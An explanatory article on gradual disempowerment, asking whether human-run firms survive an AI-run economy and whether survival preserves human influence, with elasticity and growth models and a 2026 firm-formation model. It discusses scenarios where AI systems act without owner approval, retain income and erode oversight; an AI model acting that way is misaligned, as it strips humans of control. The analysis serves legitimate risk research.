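# Survival of Human-Run Organizations and Retained Human Influence in an AI-Dominated Economy

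## What disempowerment accounts claim, and four things that "humans remain" can mean

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose control of their civilization to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing control or even seeking power. Firms, governments and households hand over work and decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible local reason, until human wishes have little effect on what the economy produces or what the state does. Most older scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by systems that turn on their makers.

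A human-run organization is a firm, agency or association in which humans make the decisions that set its goals, spending and staffing. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make those decisions, regardless of who legally owns it. Some accounts of disempowerment predict that competition will drive every human-run organization out of business. Others predict that such organizations will keep a lasting niche, a part of the economy where they can cover their costs even though AI-run rivals are cheaper or more capable overall. How much better the second outcome would be for humans depends on what "humans remain" means, because a human-run firm can stay open for a century without its managers' decisions affecting anything important.

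### Why economies and states serve people

Most of the later debate responds to one argument, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented in *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They had circulated a first version that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument starts from the question of why economies and states mostly deliver things that people want.

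People have some of their influence through explicit control, by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from dependence. An economy that runs on human labour and thinking stops when people stop working, so whoever is in charge has to keep them alive, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, where "alignment" is the field's term for the fit between what a system does and what humans want. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

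Taxation is one of their examples. A government funded by taxes on wages loses revenue when its citizens fall ill, emigrate or strike, but one funded by taxes on AI profits does not. The lay summary of *Position* concludes that the latter will have little incentive to secure its citizens' representation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees with nearly all of the argument but doubts that taxes matter so much. He puts more weight on rulers needing people to turn up for work and having to worry about rebellion. On both accounts, much of ordinary people's influence comes from being useful or being able to cause trouble, and AI threatens both.

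Competition pushes managers to hand control to AI systems even when they don't want to. If a freight company's managers read every contract before signing it, while a rival lets an AI system negotiate and sign thousands an hour, the rival can quote faster and cheaper. The first company must then copy the rival or shrink, and managers who hold out lose their place to those who don't. The lay summary describes the same pressure in labour markets, government, culture and even friendship. Mowshowitz adds a premise he thinks the paper needs: AI systems that act on their own are more efficient than those that wait for an owner's approval, so owners who insist on approving decisions lose to owners who don't.

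Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressures in one domain spread to others, which makes it harder for people to stop this through politics. Companies that gain by replacing workers have a strong incentive to spend their growing income on shaping policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies increase their income further. The state, which might have protected human economic power, then comes under the influence of the firms that are eroding it.

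In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario contains feedback that reinforces the danger but none that dampens it, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies interpret what is happening to them and fight about it. He lists mechanisms that could redirect or reverse the process, including mass mobilization, countries adopting AI at different speeds, and reactance, the tendency of people to push back when they feel their freedom shrinking. His objection to how the scenario treats conflict is fair but goes a little far. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect it to fail because effects in one domain spread to others. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the resistance would be, and his mechanisms widen the range of possible futures without showing that humans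 would do well in most of them.

### Winner-take-all and niche-sustaining models

The claim that holdouts lose their place can mean either that they all disappear or that some survive in a niche, and economic models of the competition differ in the same way. In a winner-take-all model, the more competitive type of organization ends up with the whole market. In a niche-sustaining model, some organizations of the less competitive type survive indefinitely.

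Suppose a human-run translation agency must charge $40 a page to cover its costs, and an AI-run agency that needs only $2 opens in the same city. In a winner-take-all outcome, customers care only about the text, so the AI-run agency charges $5, every customer switches to it, and the human-run agency closes. In a niche outcome, five hundred couples a year want a human interpreter standing next to them at their wedding and will pay $400 for it. The human-run agency lets most of its staff go and gives up documents, but the wedding work means it never closes, even though its rival is cheaper at everything.

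*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a formal winner-take-all model, with workers in place of firms. It defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans. As artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can, gradually takes over the labour, the human wage decays exponentially and human economic power eventually collapses completely. This collapse follows from the definition, because once AGI performs all the labour, humans earn no labour income and their fraction of it is zero, however fast or slowly wages fell. The measure excludes income from dividends or rent, and according to the paper, economic power passes to those who control AGI production, who may well be human.

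The two kinds of model can be compatible. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) derives both outcomes, at different stages, from one set of assumptions. In its model, humans and AI systems with different mixtures of skills form competing firms. Even when AI is more capable than the average human, a team of humans with complementary skills can outperform it. The outcome depends on how well AI systems coordinate. Every firm today has a size beyond which managing more people costs more than it brings in. If AI systems coordinate well enough to escape that limit, the market shifts abruptly towards large, concentrated firms made up mostly of AI. Where such firms outcompete human ones, human employment also falls suddenly. A human team's success today could therefore be good evidence of how well AI systems currently coordinate, but rather poor evidence that humans have a lasting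 niche.

Other writers expect people to keep a role for longer. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) collects several of their arguments and then argues against them. The economics writer Noah Smith holds that well-paid human jobs may survive even if AI does every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world where feeding people competes with powering computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects humans to keep an edge over AI because people care about one another, which is roughly what the wedding interpreter's business relies on.

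Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition displaces everyone who resists, and that humans lose influence as a result. A niche-sustaining model accepts the competition but denies that the displacement is ever complete, which seems to avoid that conclusion. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, says that where AI complements humans, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". But people can be present in an economy without being indispensable to it. The interpreter matters a great deal to the couples she stands beside, yet the AI-run agency across the street would lose nothing if she retired.

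A niche also protects only against competition, which may be only part of the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's co-authors, says it is unfortunate that many readers took the argument to be almost entirely about competitive pressure. Some patterns in society gain influence even without such pressure, and some technologies make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage. The post warns that readers who miss this may think controlling competition would fully solve the problem. Even a proof that human-run firms can withstand competition may therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

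### What counts as disempowerment

Whether the niche breaks the chain depends on what the paper means by disempowerment, the last step in the chain. The definition is in the last of the paper's six core claims, all of which Mowshowitz reproduces. Disempowered humans are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". If disempowerment goes far enough, they may be unable even to feed and protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss could be effectively irreversible, which is why they call it an existential catastrophe.

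The definition has two parts, resources and outcomes, and neither refers to organizations. Humans could be disempowered in a world with a million human-run firms if the firms' owners and workers neither commanded resources nor got the outcomes they wanted, and humans could avoid disempowerment without any such firms if they still had both. The argument treats the displacement of human-run organizations as one cause of disempowerment, so showing that displacement would be incomplete removes that cause but does not settle whether disempowerment occurs.

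Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose their share of economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. Niches bear most directly on the second. A wedding interpreter, for example, can earn a living without having any say in where the economy is going.

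Later writers define disempowerment differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is strong and effective influence. Agency here means the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost this ability and have no realistic means of regaining it. Temporary delegation does not qualify, nor does dependence alone. The paper treats institutions as instruments through which people exercise agency, and it allows for a future in which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone. Even a large number of human-run businesses would therefore not raise the score unless people could use them to exercise such influence.

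*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, applies "disempowerment" to something much smaller. Its term "situational disempowerment" roughly means that a conversation with an assistant leaves a person with a distorted view of the world or acting against their own values. Privacy restrictions confine the study to single conversations. Its measure can move independently of the economic ones. For example, every user of an AI assistant could be clear-headed and true to their values while humans as a group received a tiny share of the world's income.

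### Four measures and one small economy

"Humans remain" can therefore mean at least four things. The first is existence, meaning that human-run organizations still operate. The second is resource share, the fraction of total income, output or wealth that humans receive or hold. The third is decision share, the fraction of economic activity that human decisions direct. The fourth is leverage, which is what others would lose if humans stopped cooperating or acted against them.

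An invented example shows how much these can differ. In an economy of 100 organizations that produce 1,000 units of output a year, humans run 60 and AI systems run 40. The human-run organizations are small. They make 30 units in total, half a unit each, and all of it goes to humans as income. The AI-run organizations make the other 970 units, about 24 each. Of that output, 776 units pay for the computing, energy and machinery that keep these organizations going, and the remaining 194 units (20%) are profit. Humans own half of the stock, so they receive half of the profit, 97 units. The AI-run organizations keep the other half.

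Humans run 60% of the organizations in this economy. They receive 127 of its 1,000 units of income, or 12.7%, with 30 units coming from their own organizations and 97 from their shares. They direct 30 of its 1,000 units of production, or 3%. All three figures describe the same economy in the same year, so someone who wanted to reassure the public could quote only the first.

The middle figure depends on an assumption unrelated to human-run organizations, because more than three quarters of human income in the example comes from shares in organizations that humans do not run. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a parameter, ζ, for the part of capital and AI income that people in the domestic economy never receive because foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep it. The example sets ζ at one half. The paper also considers a "dual human–TAI economy", in which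 transformative AI (TAI) administers a steadily growing part of production. In that case, it expects the AI systems' part of capital income to approach 100% as they reinvest their earnings in more computing hardware and robots. If humans in the small economy likewise received none of the AI-run profits, their income would fall from 127 units to 30 and their resource share from 12.7% to 3%, even though all 60 human-run organizations would still be open and producing exactly what they did before.

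Some readers will think the 3% for decisions is too low, since humans own half of the stock and owners are supposed to have a say. As Mowshowitz reads him, the economist Tyler Cowen had a similar reaction to the original paper, that humans will own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that this inference is very often false, because many owners will choose to let the systems act on their own. Under the definitions used here, an organization counts as human-run, and its output moves into the human column, if the shareholders really set its goals, spending and staffing, but not if they only collect dividends. Readers might also think 3% is too low because customers steer production by what they buy. Crediting humans with everything they buy would bring the figure closer to the 12.7% of income they have to spend, which is still far below 60%.

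Leverage cannot be calculated from the numbers given so far. Suppose first that the 30 human-made units are haircuts, restaurant meals and live music, which humans sell to one another. If every human-run organization closed, the AI-run ones would still produce their 970 units. Now suppose instead that a few of the 30 units are the upkeep of electrical substations that the AI-run organizations cannot yet maintain, and that half of their production would stop without this work. A walkout would then cut AI-run output by 485 units, in addition to the 30 human-made units lost. Existence, resource share and decision share are the same in both cases, but humans have no bargaining power in the first and could ask for a great deal in the second.

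Mohseni expresses this difference as the AI's independence, θ, which is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps when humans no longer receive enough to sustain their labour and institutions. θ is 1 in the haircut economy and 0.5 in the substation economy. The second source of human leverage in his model is the loss that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, measured relative to what the AI can produce. Neither quantity necessarily depends on the number of human-run organizations, so one union of substation engineers might have more leverage than fifty-nine theatres.

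The small economy also illustrates the two degrees of disempowerment. Suppose that before AI the same people produced 100 units and received all of them. They now receive 127, so they are 27% richer, but their share has dropped from 100% to 12.7%. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if the things people need to live grew so expensive that 127 units no longer paid for them. These figures are for humans as a group and don't show how income is divided among them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that is sceptical of the paper, points out that only a small fraction of humans own much capital. The 97 units of dividends might go to a few thousand households, with everyone else living on the 30. The essay roughly guesses that such extreme concentration of power among humans is ten times as likely as an outcome in which every human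 loses power even though AI systems do what their users want.

### Survival and influence as separate questions

If human-run organizations can survive without human influence, and human influence can survive without them, there are four possible outcomes, two of which are familiar. In one, human-run organizations survive because others need what they make, and humans keep their influence. In the other, the organizations disappear and humans lose their influence, as in the winner-take-all reading of Kulveit and colleagues.

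Of the other two, influence without human-run organizations is the more contested. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a version in which AI systems do practically all of the work and make practically all of the decisions, while humans own the capital and collect the income from it. Under this version, governments tax anything AI systems earn for themselves at more than half and give the proceeds to humans. The legal analysis *How to Count AIs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. It proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", and grants that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but notes that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Both versions are coherent, but they depend on AI systems and governments remaining willing to serve people whose work they no longer need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect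 that willingness to weaken.

The remaining outcome, in which human-run organizations survive but human influence does not, requires much less. The small economy reaches it as soon as humans lose their dividends and have no substations to look after. The 60 human-run organizations can stay solvent, popular and well managed. The economy around them only has to grow so large and independent that nobody else needs them.

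| | Humans keep influence | Humans lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-run organizations survive** | Human-run firms maintain the substations that AI-run organizations depend on, and can bargain with the threat of stopping work. | Human-run firms sell haircuts and live music to other humans, while AI systems administer nearly all production and keep the income from it, as in the dual economy of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. |
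| **Human-run organizations do not survive** | AI systems run every firm, and humans own the capital, vote and collect taxes, as in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. | Every organization that refused to delegate has closed, and governments live on AI profits and have little reason to listen to citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. |

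## How human-run firms can multiply while their share of the economy shrinks

In the usual economic model of a market with room for many firms, the number of human-run firms can grow while their share of spending shrinks. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published the standard version in 1977. Buyers in the model like variety, so they spread their spending over several products instead of buying only the cheapest, and a more expensive product loses only some of its customers. The human-run firms' share of spending leaves out dividends, so if people own stock in AI-run firms, their total share of resources could be larger.

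### Prices and the human share of spending

Suppose a town has human-run and AI-run restaurants, and diners enjoy both kinds equally. A meal costs p_H at a human-run restaurant and p_A at an AI-run one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far diners move towards the cheaper kind. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI adoption in developing economies, applies the same quantity to workers and AI, defining it as how easily firms can switch between the two when relative prices change.

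The model writes the diners' satisfaction from q_H human-run meals and q_A AI-run meals as

U = (q_H^((σ−1)/σ) + q_A^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Diners get the most from their money when the last dollar they spend on each kind adds the same satisfaction. That happens when

q_H / q_A = (p_H / p_A)^(−σ)

Multiplying each quantity by its price gives the ratio of spending on human-run meals to spending on AI-run meals:

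(p_H q_H) / (p_A q_A) = (p_H / p_A)^(1−σ)

If a meal costs $20 at a human-run restaurant and $10 at an AI-run one, and σ is 4, diners buy sixteen meals at AI-run restaurants for every one at a human-run restaurant. They spend $160 at AI-run restaurants for every $20 at human-run ones, so the human-run restaurants get 11.1% of the money. If their meals cost ten times as much as those at AI-run restaurants, they get 0.1%.

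| σ | Human share, price ratio 2 | Price ratio 10 | Price ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 41.4% | 24.0% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The human share falls along the rows where σ is above 1 and rises along the row where it is below 1. If human-run meals become 1% more expensive relative to the others, the restaurants earn 1% more on each meal, but the number they sell drops by about σ percent relative to the others. With σ at 4, they sell 4% fewer meals and lose about 3% of their relative revenue. With σ at 0.5, they sell 0.5% fewer, but the higher price more than makes up for it. With σ at exactly 1, the two effects cancel, whatever the price gap.

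At σ = 0.5 and a price ratio of 10, human-run restaurants serve only 24% of the meals but collect 76% of the money. Economists see the same pattern across whole sectors. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an elasticity of one (the Cobb–Douglas case) keeps each sector's share of employment fixed. When the elasticity is lower, a sector that doesn't grow while another does becomes a bottleneck and attracts workers. The paper's example is software that stays the same while the useful AI services in devices increase.

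Restaurants are unlikely to work like this, because a diner can eat at an AI-run restaurant instead of a human-run one, whereas a better device does not replace the software it runs. σ is probably well above 1 for most products that both kinds of firm sell to the same customers. In the limit, where buyers see no difference between the products, any price gap gives the cheaper side all the sales, and the model becomes winner-take-all.

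A group's income can rise while its share of the economy falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers labour's share of income once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (σ) exceeds 1, but lowers wages only once σ exceeds about 3. Between these values, wages rise while labour's share falls, which is relative disempowerment on a small scale for people who live on wages.

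### How many firms the share supports

A tiny share of a large economy can pay for a lot of restaurants. Under this kind of demand, a firm that maximizes profit charges σ/(σ−1) times what it costs to make one more unit. With σ at 4, a meal that costs $3 to make sells for $4, and a quarter of revenue is operating profit. In general, operating profit is revenue divided by σ. It has to cover the firm's fixed costs, such as rent, licences and equipment, and a firm that cannot cover them closes. If human-run firms receive a fraction s of total spending E, and each has fixed costs F, the number that can survive is

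N = sE / (σF)

Suppose σ is 4 and F is 50. Total spending is 1,000,000 at first, and human-run firms receive 0.1% of it, or 1,000. Their combined operating profit is 250, enough to support 5 firms. Some years later, total spending has grown to 10,000,000 and the human share has fallen to 0.05%. Human-run firms now receive 5,000 and make an operating profit of 1,250, enough to support 25 firms. The number of firms has risen fivefold even though their share of spending has halved. With σ at 4, the share halves when the price ratio rises from 10 to 12.6.

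The human-run firms survive because the rest of the economy grows. Each needs revenue of 200, which is 0.02% of the original total spending of 1,000,000. If total spending had stayed at that level, the last human-run firm would have closed once its prices passed about seventeen times those of its AI-run rivals. The share formula gives a share above zero at any finite price ratio, but fixed costs set a minimum size for a niche.

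The example assumes a human share without explaining what sustains it. If diners see all restaurants as equally good substitutes, whoever runs them, and both kinds can open freely, the two kinds will coexist only by coincidence. Whichever kind earns more relative to its fixed costs will keep opening branches, drawing revenue from the other until none of the other kind is left. Human-run restaurants can keep a lasting niche only if diners switch less readily between the two kinds than between restaurants of the same kind, as they would if they saw a human-run meal as a different product. Buyers do not always make this distinction. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), telling buyers whether a person had designed a computer game did not raise their willingness to pay. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a separate market of limited size sustains the human firms.

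Powerful intermediaries can also keep human producers barely in business. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that earns money from both AI-generated content and human creators' work. In one case, the platform does best by selling as much AI content as it can without driving a creator out, which leaves that creator the bare minimum needed to stay. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) likewise finds that AI lowers demand for human work while creators remain economically indispensable, because subscribers want some of what they make and AI developers need it as training data. In both models, creators lose sales, which a count of active creators would not show.

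### Unequal growth

A sector's share can also shrink because another sector grows faster, even if relative prices never change. Suppose a human-run sector starts with 90% of output and grows by 2% a year, while an AI-run sector starts with 10% and grows by 10% a year.

| Year | Human-run output | AI-run output | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 29 | 160 | 159 | 50% |
| 50 | 242 | 1,174 | 17% |
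| 100 | 652 | 137,806 | 0.5% |

After a century, the human-run sector is about seven times its original size and has not had a bad year, but it produces about 0.5% of the economy's output.

The firms behave the same way throughout the hundred years, and the human share falls only because the AI sector grows faster. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to this kind of change in organizations. It splits the change in an average into the effects of selection between groups and selection within them. Only selection between groups operates in the growth example. The resulting annual loss in the human share equals the human share times the AI share times the gap in growth rates, divided by the growth factor of the whole economy. In the first year that is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.08 / 1.028, or 0.7 percentage points. By the time the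 sectors are equal in size, the loss is 1.9 points a year. The human-run sector therefore loses its majority in the thirtieth year, whereas extrapolating from the first year's loss would put that more than half a century away.

The dual economy in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* follows this pattern, with the AI side taking a growing share. The paper adds that inequality within the human part may stay fairly limited, provided the AI systems respect human property rights in physical capital. The 2% growth in the example depends on the same condition, because a human-run sector that cannot keep its buildings and machines will not grow. Sevenfold growth in that sector would look like prosperity to the people in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that relative disempowerment will come with substantial growth and apparent prosperity, which could mask the shift in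 economic power.

A formal model by the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about workers. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarizes it, machines eventually do every task that growth depends on, leaving humans with supplementary work. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of GDP goes to zero as computing power expands. Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* disagrees, arguing that somebody has to verify what AI systems produce. It argues that if these systems act at scale without enough human oversight, they fill the economy with output that only looks valuable and that erodes the capital stock. This objection holds as long as people are better than other AI systems at verification, which may soon change.

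### What would stop the decline

If both sectors grew by 2% a year, the human-run share would stay at 90%. It would still be 77% after a century if the AI-run sector grew by 3% and the human-run sector by 2%. But growth rates are unlikely to stay that close where AI systems can reinvest their earnings in more computers and robots while human-run firms depend on a slowly growing supply of people.

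An elasticity at or below 1 would stop the decline in the human share of spending even if the growth rates stayed far apart. The table above values both sectors' output at unchanged relative prices, but rapid growth in AI-run output would make it cheaper relative to human-run output. If buyers have the same tastes as the diners, the ratio of spending on human-run output to spending on AI-run output changes in proportion to the ratio of their quantities raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. A human-run sector that starts with 90% of spending and grows 2% a year while the AI-run sector grows 10% ends the century with about 3% of spending at σ = 4. It still has 90% at σ = 1 and has more than 99.9% at σ = 0.5.

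*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves this for an economy where output depends on cognitive and physical work, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them, and where machines can never do at least one essential physical job. Labour's share of output then settles at β, the weight of physical work in production, however much computing power the economy acquires. If β were 0.3, labour would keep 30% of output indefinitely. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that when tasks are complements, with an elasticity below one, a firm that eliminates human tasks also reduces its output, which restrains automation.

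The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that there is a job machines can never do. A low elasticity protects people only while they supply something AI does not. In Wossnig's (2026) *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, labour's share falls even with a low elasticity of 0.6 between workers and machines, because the simulation moves tasks from workers to machines on a fixed schedule until machines do nearly all of them. Labour's share ends near 40% if the economy creates few new tasks for people, and near 60% if it creates many. Wossnig adds that the elasticity's value is empirically contested and may not be stable.

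The decline would also stop if the cost gap stopped widening, though the human share could still be tiny. If human-run goods never cost more than ten times as much as AI-run ones, humans keep 24% of spending at σ = 1.5 and 0.1% at σ = 4. The incentive to automate pushes against any such limit, and the blogger lydianottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that somebody has this incentive as long as human wages are significant. The post discusses a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there is no maximum, there are always jobs that machines cannot yet do, but if there is one, automation passes it in finite time. lydianottingham initially hoped for endless complexity but came to doubt that it would save the wage share.

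Some models keep humans in work by assuming that they keep an advantage over AI. In *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025), firms shift each type of work towards humans or AI, whichever has the higher payoff. The automated fraction of complex work falls from 5% in 2025 to below 1% by 2045 because the model assumes that using humans for this work has the higher payoff throughout those twenty years. A sceptic would want the paper to show that this advantage would last.

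### Models and markets with both numbers

Few models of competition between human and AI producers give both the number of human producers who survive and their market share. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives both. In its model, AI content costs 5% as much to make as human content but can reach only 65% of its quality, and consumers differ in how much they care about quality. Before AI arrives, human creators sell to 14.4% of consumers at a price of 2.32. Afterwards, they sell to 12.8% at 2.00, while AI content sells to 35.4% at 1.10. Most buyers of AI content previously bought nothing.

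The humans in this market lose only one customer in nine. Multiplying prices by customers, however, shows their revenue falling by 23% and their share of spending falling from 100% to about 40%. (The paper puts the fall in the average price at 72.3%, but its own prices and quantities give about 42%, so its numbers are best taken as an illustration.)

Zhang and Zhang also simulate 50 human creators who learn by trial and error whether to retrain, adopt AI or leave. Nearly all of them disappear between periods 40 and 60 of the 200-period simulation. A group of about 18% of the original number then settles into highly creative work, with 16.4% of the market. Zhang and Zhang tuned the parameters so that some humans would remain, using a search that rewarded human survival and penalized early extinction. The simulation can therefore illustrate how much of a market a surviving niche might hold,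 but it is not evidence that such a niche will survive.

Sales of self-published novels provide a partial check from a real market. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 such novels on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, books with no detected AI text fell from nearly all sales to about 60%. Total unit sales in the sample grew 7.3-fold over roughly the same period, so sales of books with no detected AI text must have grown about fourfold even as their share fell.

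This appears to fit the model, but the sample contains only titles released since January 2023, so it began almost empty and much of the growth comes from how the researchers built it. Revenue per title is a fairer measure because Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books over the same launch period, up to 90 days after release. For books without AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Under the survival condition, this means each writer has less revenue to cover the fixed cost of writing a book. Revenue per title rose by 35% in the remaining genre, fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common. The comparison is observational, so something other than AI could explain part of the pattern.

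On a large stock-image platform, the number of human producers fell along with their share. The platform began to accept AI-generated pictures in December 2022, except in markets where brand names created legal problems. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used these excepted markets as a control group in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. The number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number who did not use generative AI fell by about 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

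Goldberg and Lam found that production in smaller, more specialized markets shifted almost completely from these artists to AI. One likely reason is that the platform charges the same price for every picture, so an artist cannot ask more for human work as the wedding interpreter can. Another is that a small market supports few high-cost producers, so low-cost producers can easily take it over. Both human and AI producers stayed in markets for pictures of people. Sellers of such pictures need a signed release from the person shown, which may be harder to obtain for an AI-generated likeness.

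In both markets the AI producers are mostly people using AI tools, so neither case shows human-run organizations competing with AI-run ones. Economy-wide models also leave out this competition. Wossnig simulates 2,000 households and a single representative firm, which pays the owner of the AI a fee worth about an eighth of total output. He writes that an AI-native company would capture the entire output of the firms it displaced. He calls competition between such companies and human incumbents "the most consequential remaining structural extension" of the model, although the largest caveat on his main result is how much of their income foreign owners take out of the country. *The AI Layoff Trap* leaves to future work the related question of how firms behave when those that automate faster can undercut their rivals and take their customers. Without a model of this competition, any figure for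 the human-run share of a whole economy, including the 0.5% above, depends on assumed growth rates.

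## A 2026 model in which humans keep their jobs in a niche market

*Organizing Intelligence*, which Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind released on 31 October 2026, models this competition. The solution gives the size of each surviving firm, whether humans, AI systems or both work in it, and what the humans earn. In the main example, after AI has surpassed people at everything, twelve of the fourteen humans still have jobs in firms that use no AI, but they earn about a fifteenth of what they did before.

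### Fourteen workers and two markets

The model distinguishes competence, which is skill at a task, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Greater competence raises a firm's output by the same proportion regardless of its size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before adding members lowers output per member.

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. These twelve specialists score 0.75 at coordination. There are also two coordinators, who score 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores at the two tasks, which is low if either average is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

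In a firm of m members with competence L and average coordination y, each member produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone in step, and it drags down output per member in a large firm as long as y is below 1. Output per member is highest at a size of

m* = 1.75/(1−y) − 1

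Output per specialist is highest in a firm of six. Two firms of six specialists produce a total of 165.3 units, while a single firm of twelve would produce 158.9. If coordination exceeds 1, output per member keeps rising as the firm grows.

Humans and AI also differ in supply. The economy has only fourteen people, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI system as it likes for 1 each. Wages are in the same unit, so a wage of 4 would pay for four AI copies. People who stay out of these firms get 0.25 elsewhere (their outside option). Because workers are scarce, they can earn far more than that when demand exceeds what they can produce. AI cannot earn such a premium, because somebody would run more copies and undercut it.

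Firms sell the same product in two markets. In a market of size N that receives Q units, buyers pay a price of

P = 0.3 × (1 − Q/(200N))

The niche market has a size of 1, so its buyers want no more than 200 units, however cheap they are. The "deep" market grows without limit, and anything that fourteen people could make would sell there for 0.3. Buyers in the niche don't care who made the product. In *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Imas describes to Patel a different kind of niche, a "relational sector" where people pay partly for a human's involvement.

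Before AI arrives, all fourteen people work for the deep market and none for the niche. They form two firms of seven, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. Specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41. A coordinator would earn 0.70 on her own, but in a team she makes six specialists more productive.

### Four regimes of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI at four levels of ability. Minimal AGI matches the average human working alone in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI exceeds every human at both tasks, and supercooperative AI has a coordination score above 1. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is both supercompetent and supercooperative. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures by multiplying each wage by the number of people who earn it.

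| Regime | AI task skill; coordination | AI firms in the deep market | Where humans work | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | none | none | all in the deep market | 4.15 | 2.41 | 54.6 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69; 0.78 | many, about 7 copies each | all in the deep market | 2.90 | 1.30 | 37.4 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12; 0.78 | many, about 7 copies each | specialists in the niche, coordinators in the deep market | 0.39 | 0.48 | 5.7 |
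| Supercooperative AI | 1.69; 1.60 | one giant firm | specialists and about one coordinator in the niche | 0.41 | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| ASI | 12; 1.05 | one giant firm | specialists in the niche | 0.27 | no job | 3.2 |

Under minimal AGI, each AI copy produces less than half as much as a member of a human team. But firms can keep adding copies until the price falls from 0.3 to 0.20, the cost of producing AI output. Nobody loses a job, though total wages fall by almost a third. Both coordinators and about five specialists work in a human firm. The other seven specialists work in AI firms, where they are a tiny minority of each workforce. AI firms supply the whole niche.

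Supercompetent AI has seven times the task skill and the same coordination, so each copy produces seven times as much, but AI firms stay at about seven copies. The price in the deep market falls to 0.028. The specialists move to the niche, where their two six-member firms supply 91% of its output. The coordinators stay in the deep market to work with AI, and now earn more than the specialists because a small improvement in coordination is worth more in a firm whose members produce more. All fourteen people still have jobs, but total wages have fallen by 90%.

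Supercooperative AI is no better at coding or writing than minimal AGI, and a single human coder is slightly more competent. It still takes over the deep market because its firms become more productive as they grow, so one giant firm can undercut everyone else there. Specialists remain in the niche market, mostly in human-only firms. One of the two coordinators loses her job because AI now coordinates better than she does.

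With ASI, the giant firm keeps the deep market and the second coordinator loses her job too. The twelve specialists still supply 88% of the niche's output. They again work in two firms of six and produce 165.3 units, only 9% less than all fourteen people produced before AI, but each unit sells for about 0.02 instead of 0.3.

Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of people with jobs falls from fourteen to twelve, and total wages fall by 94%. In announcing the paper, Imas says that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. On the path through supercompetence, nine tenths of wages disappear before anyone is out of work, so employment figures would give almost no warning.

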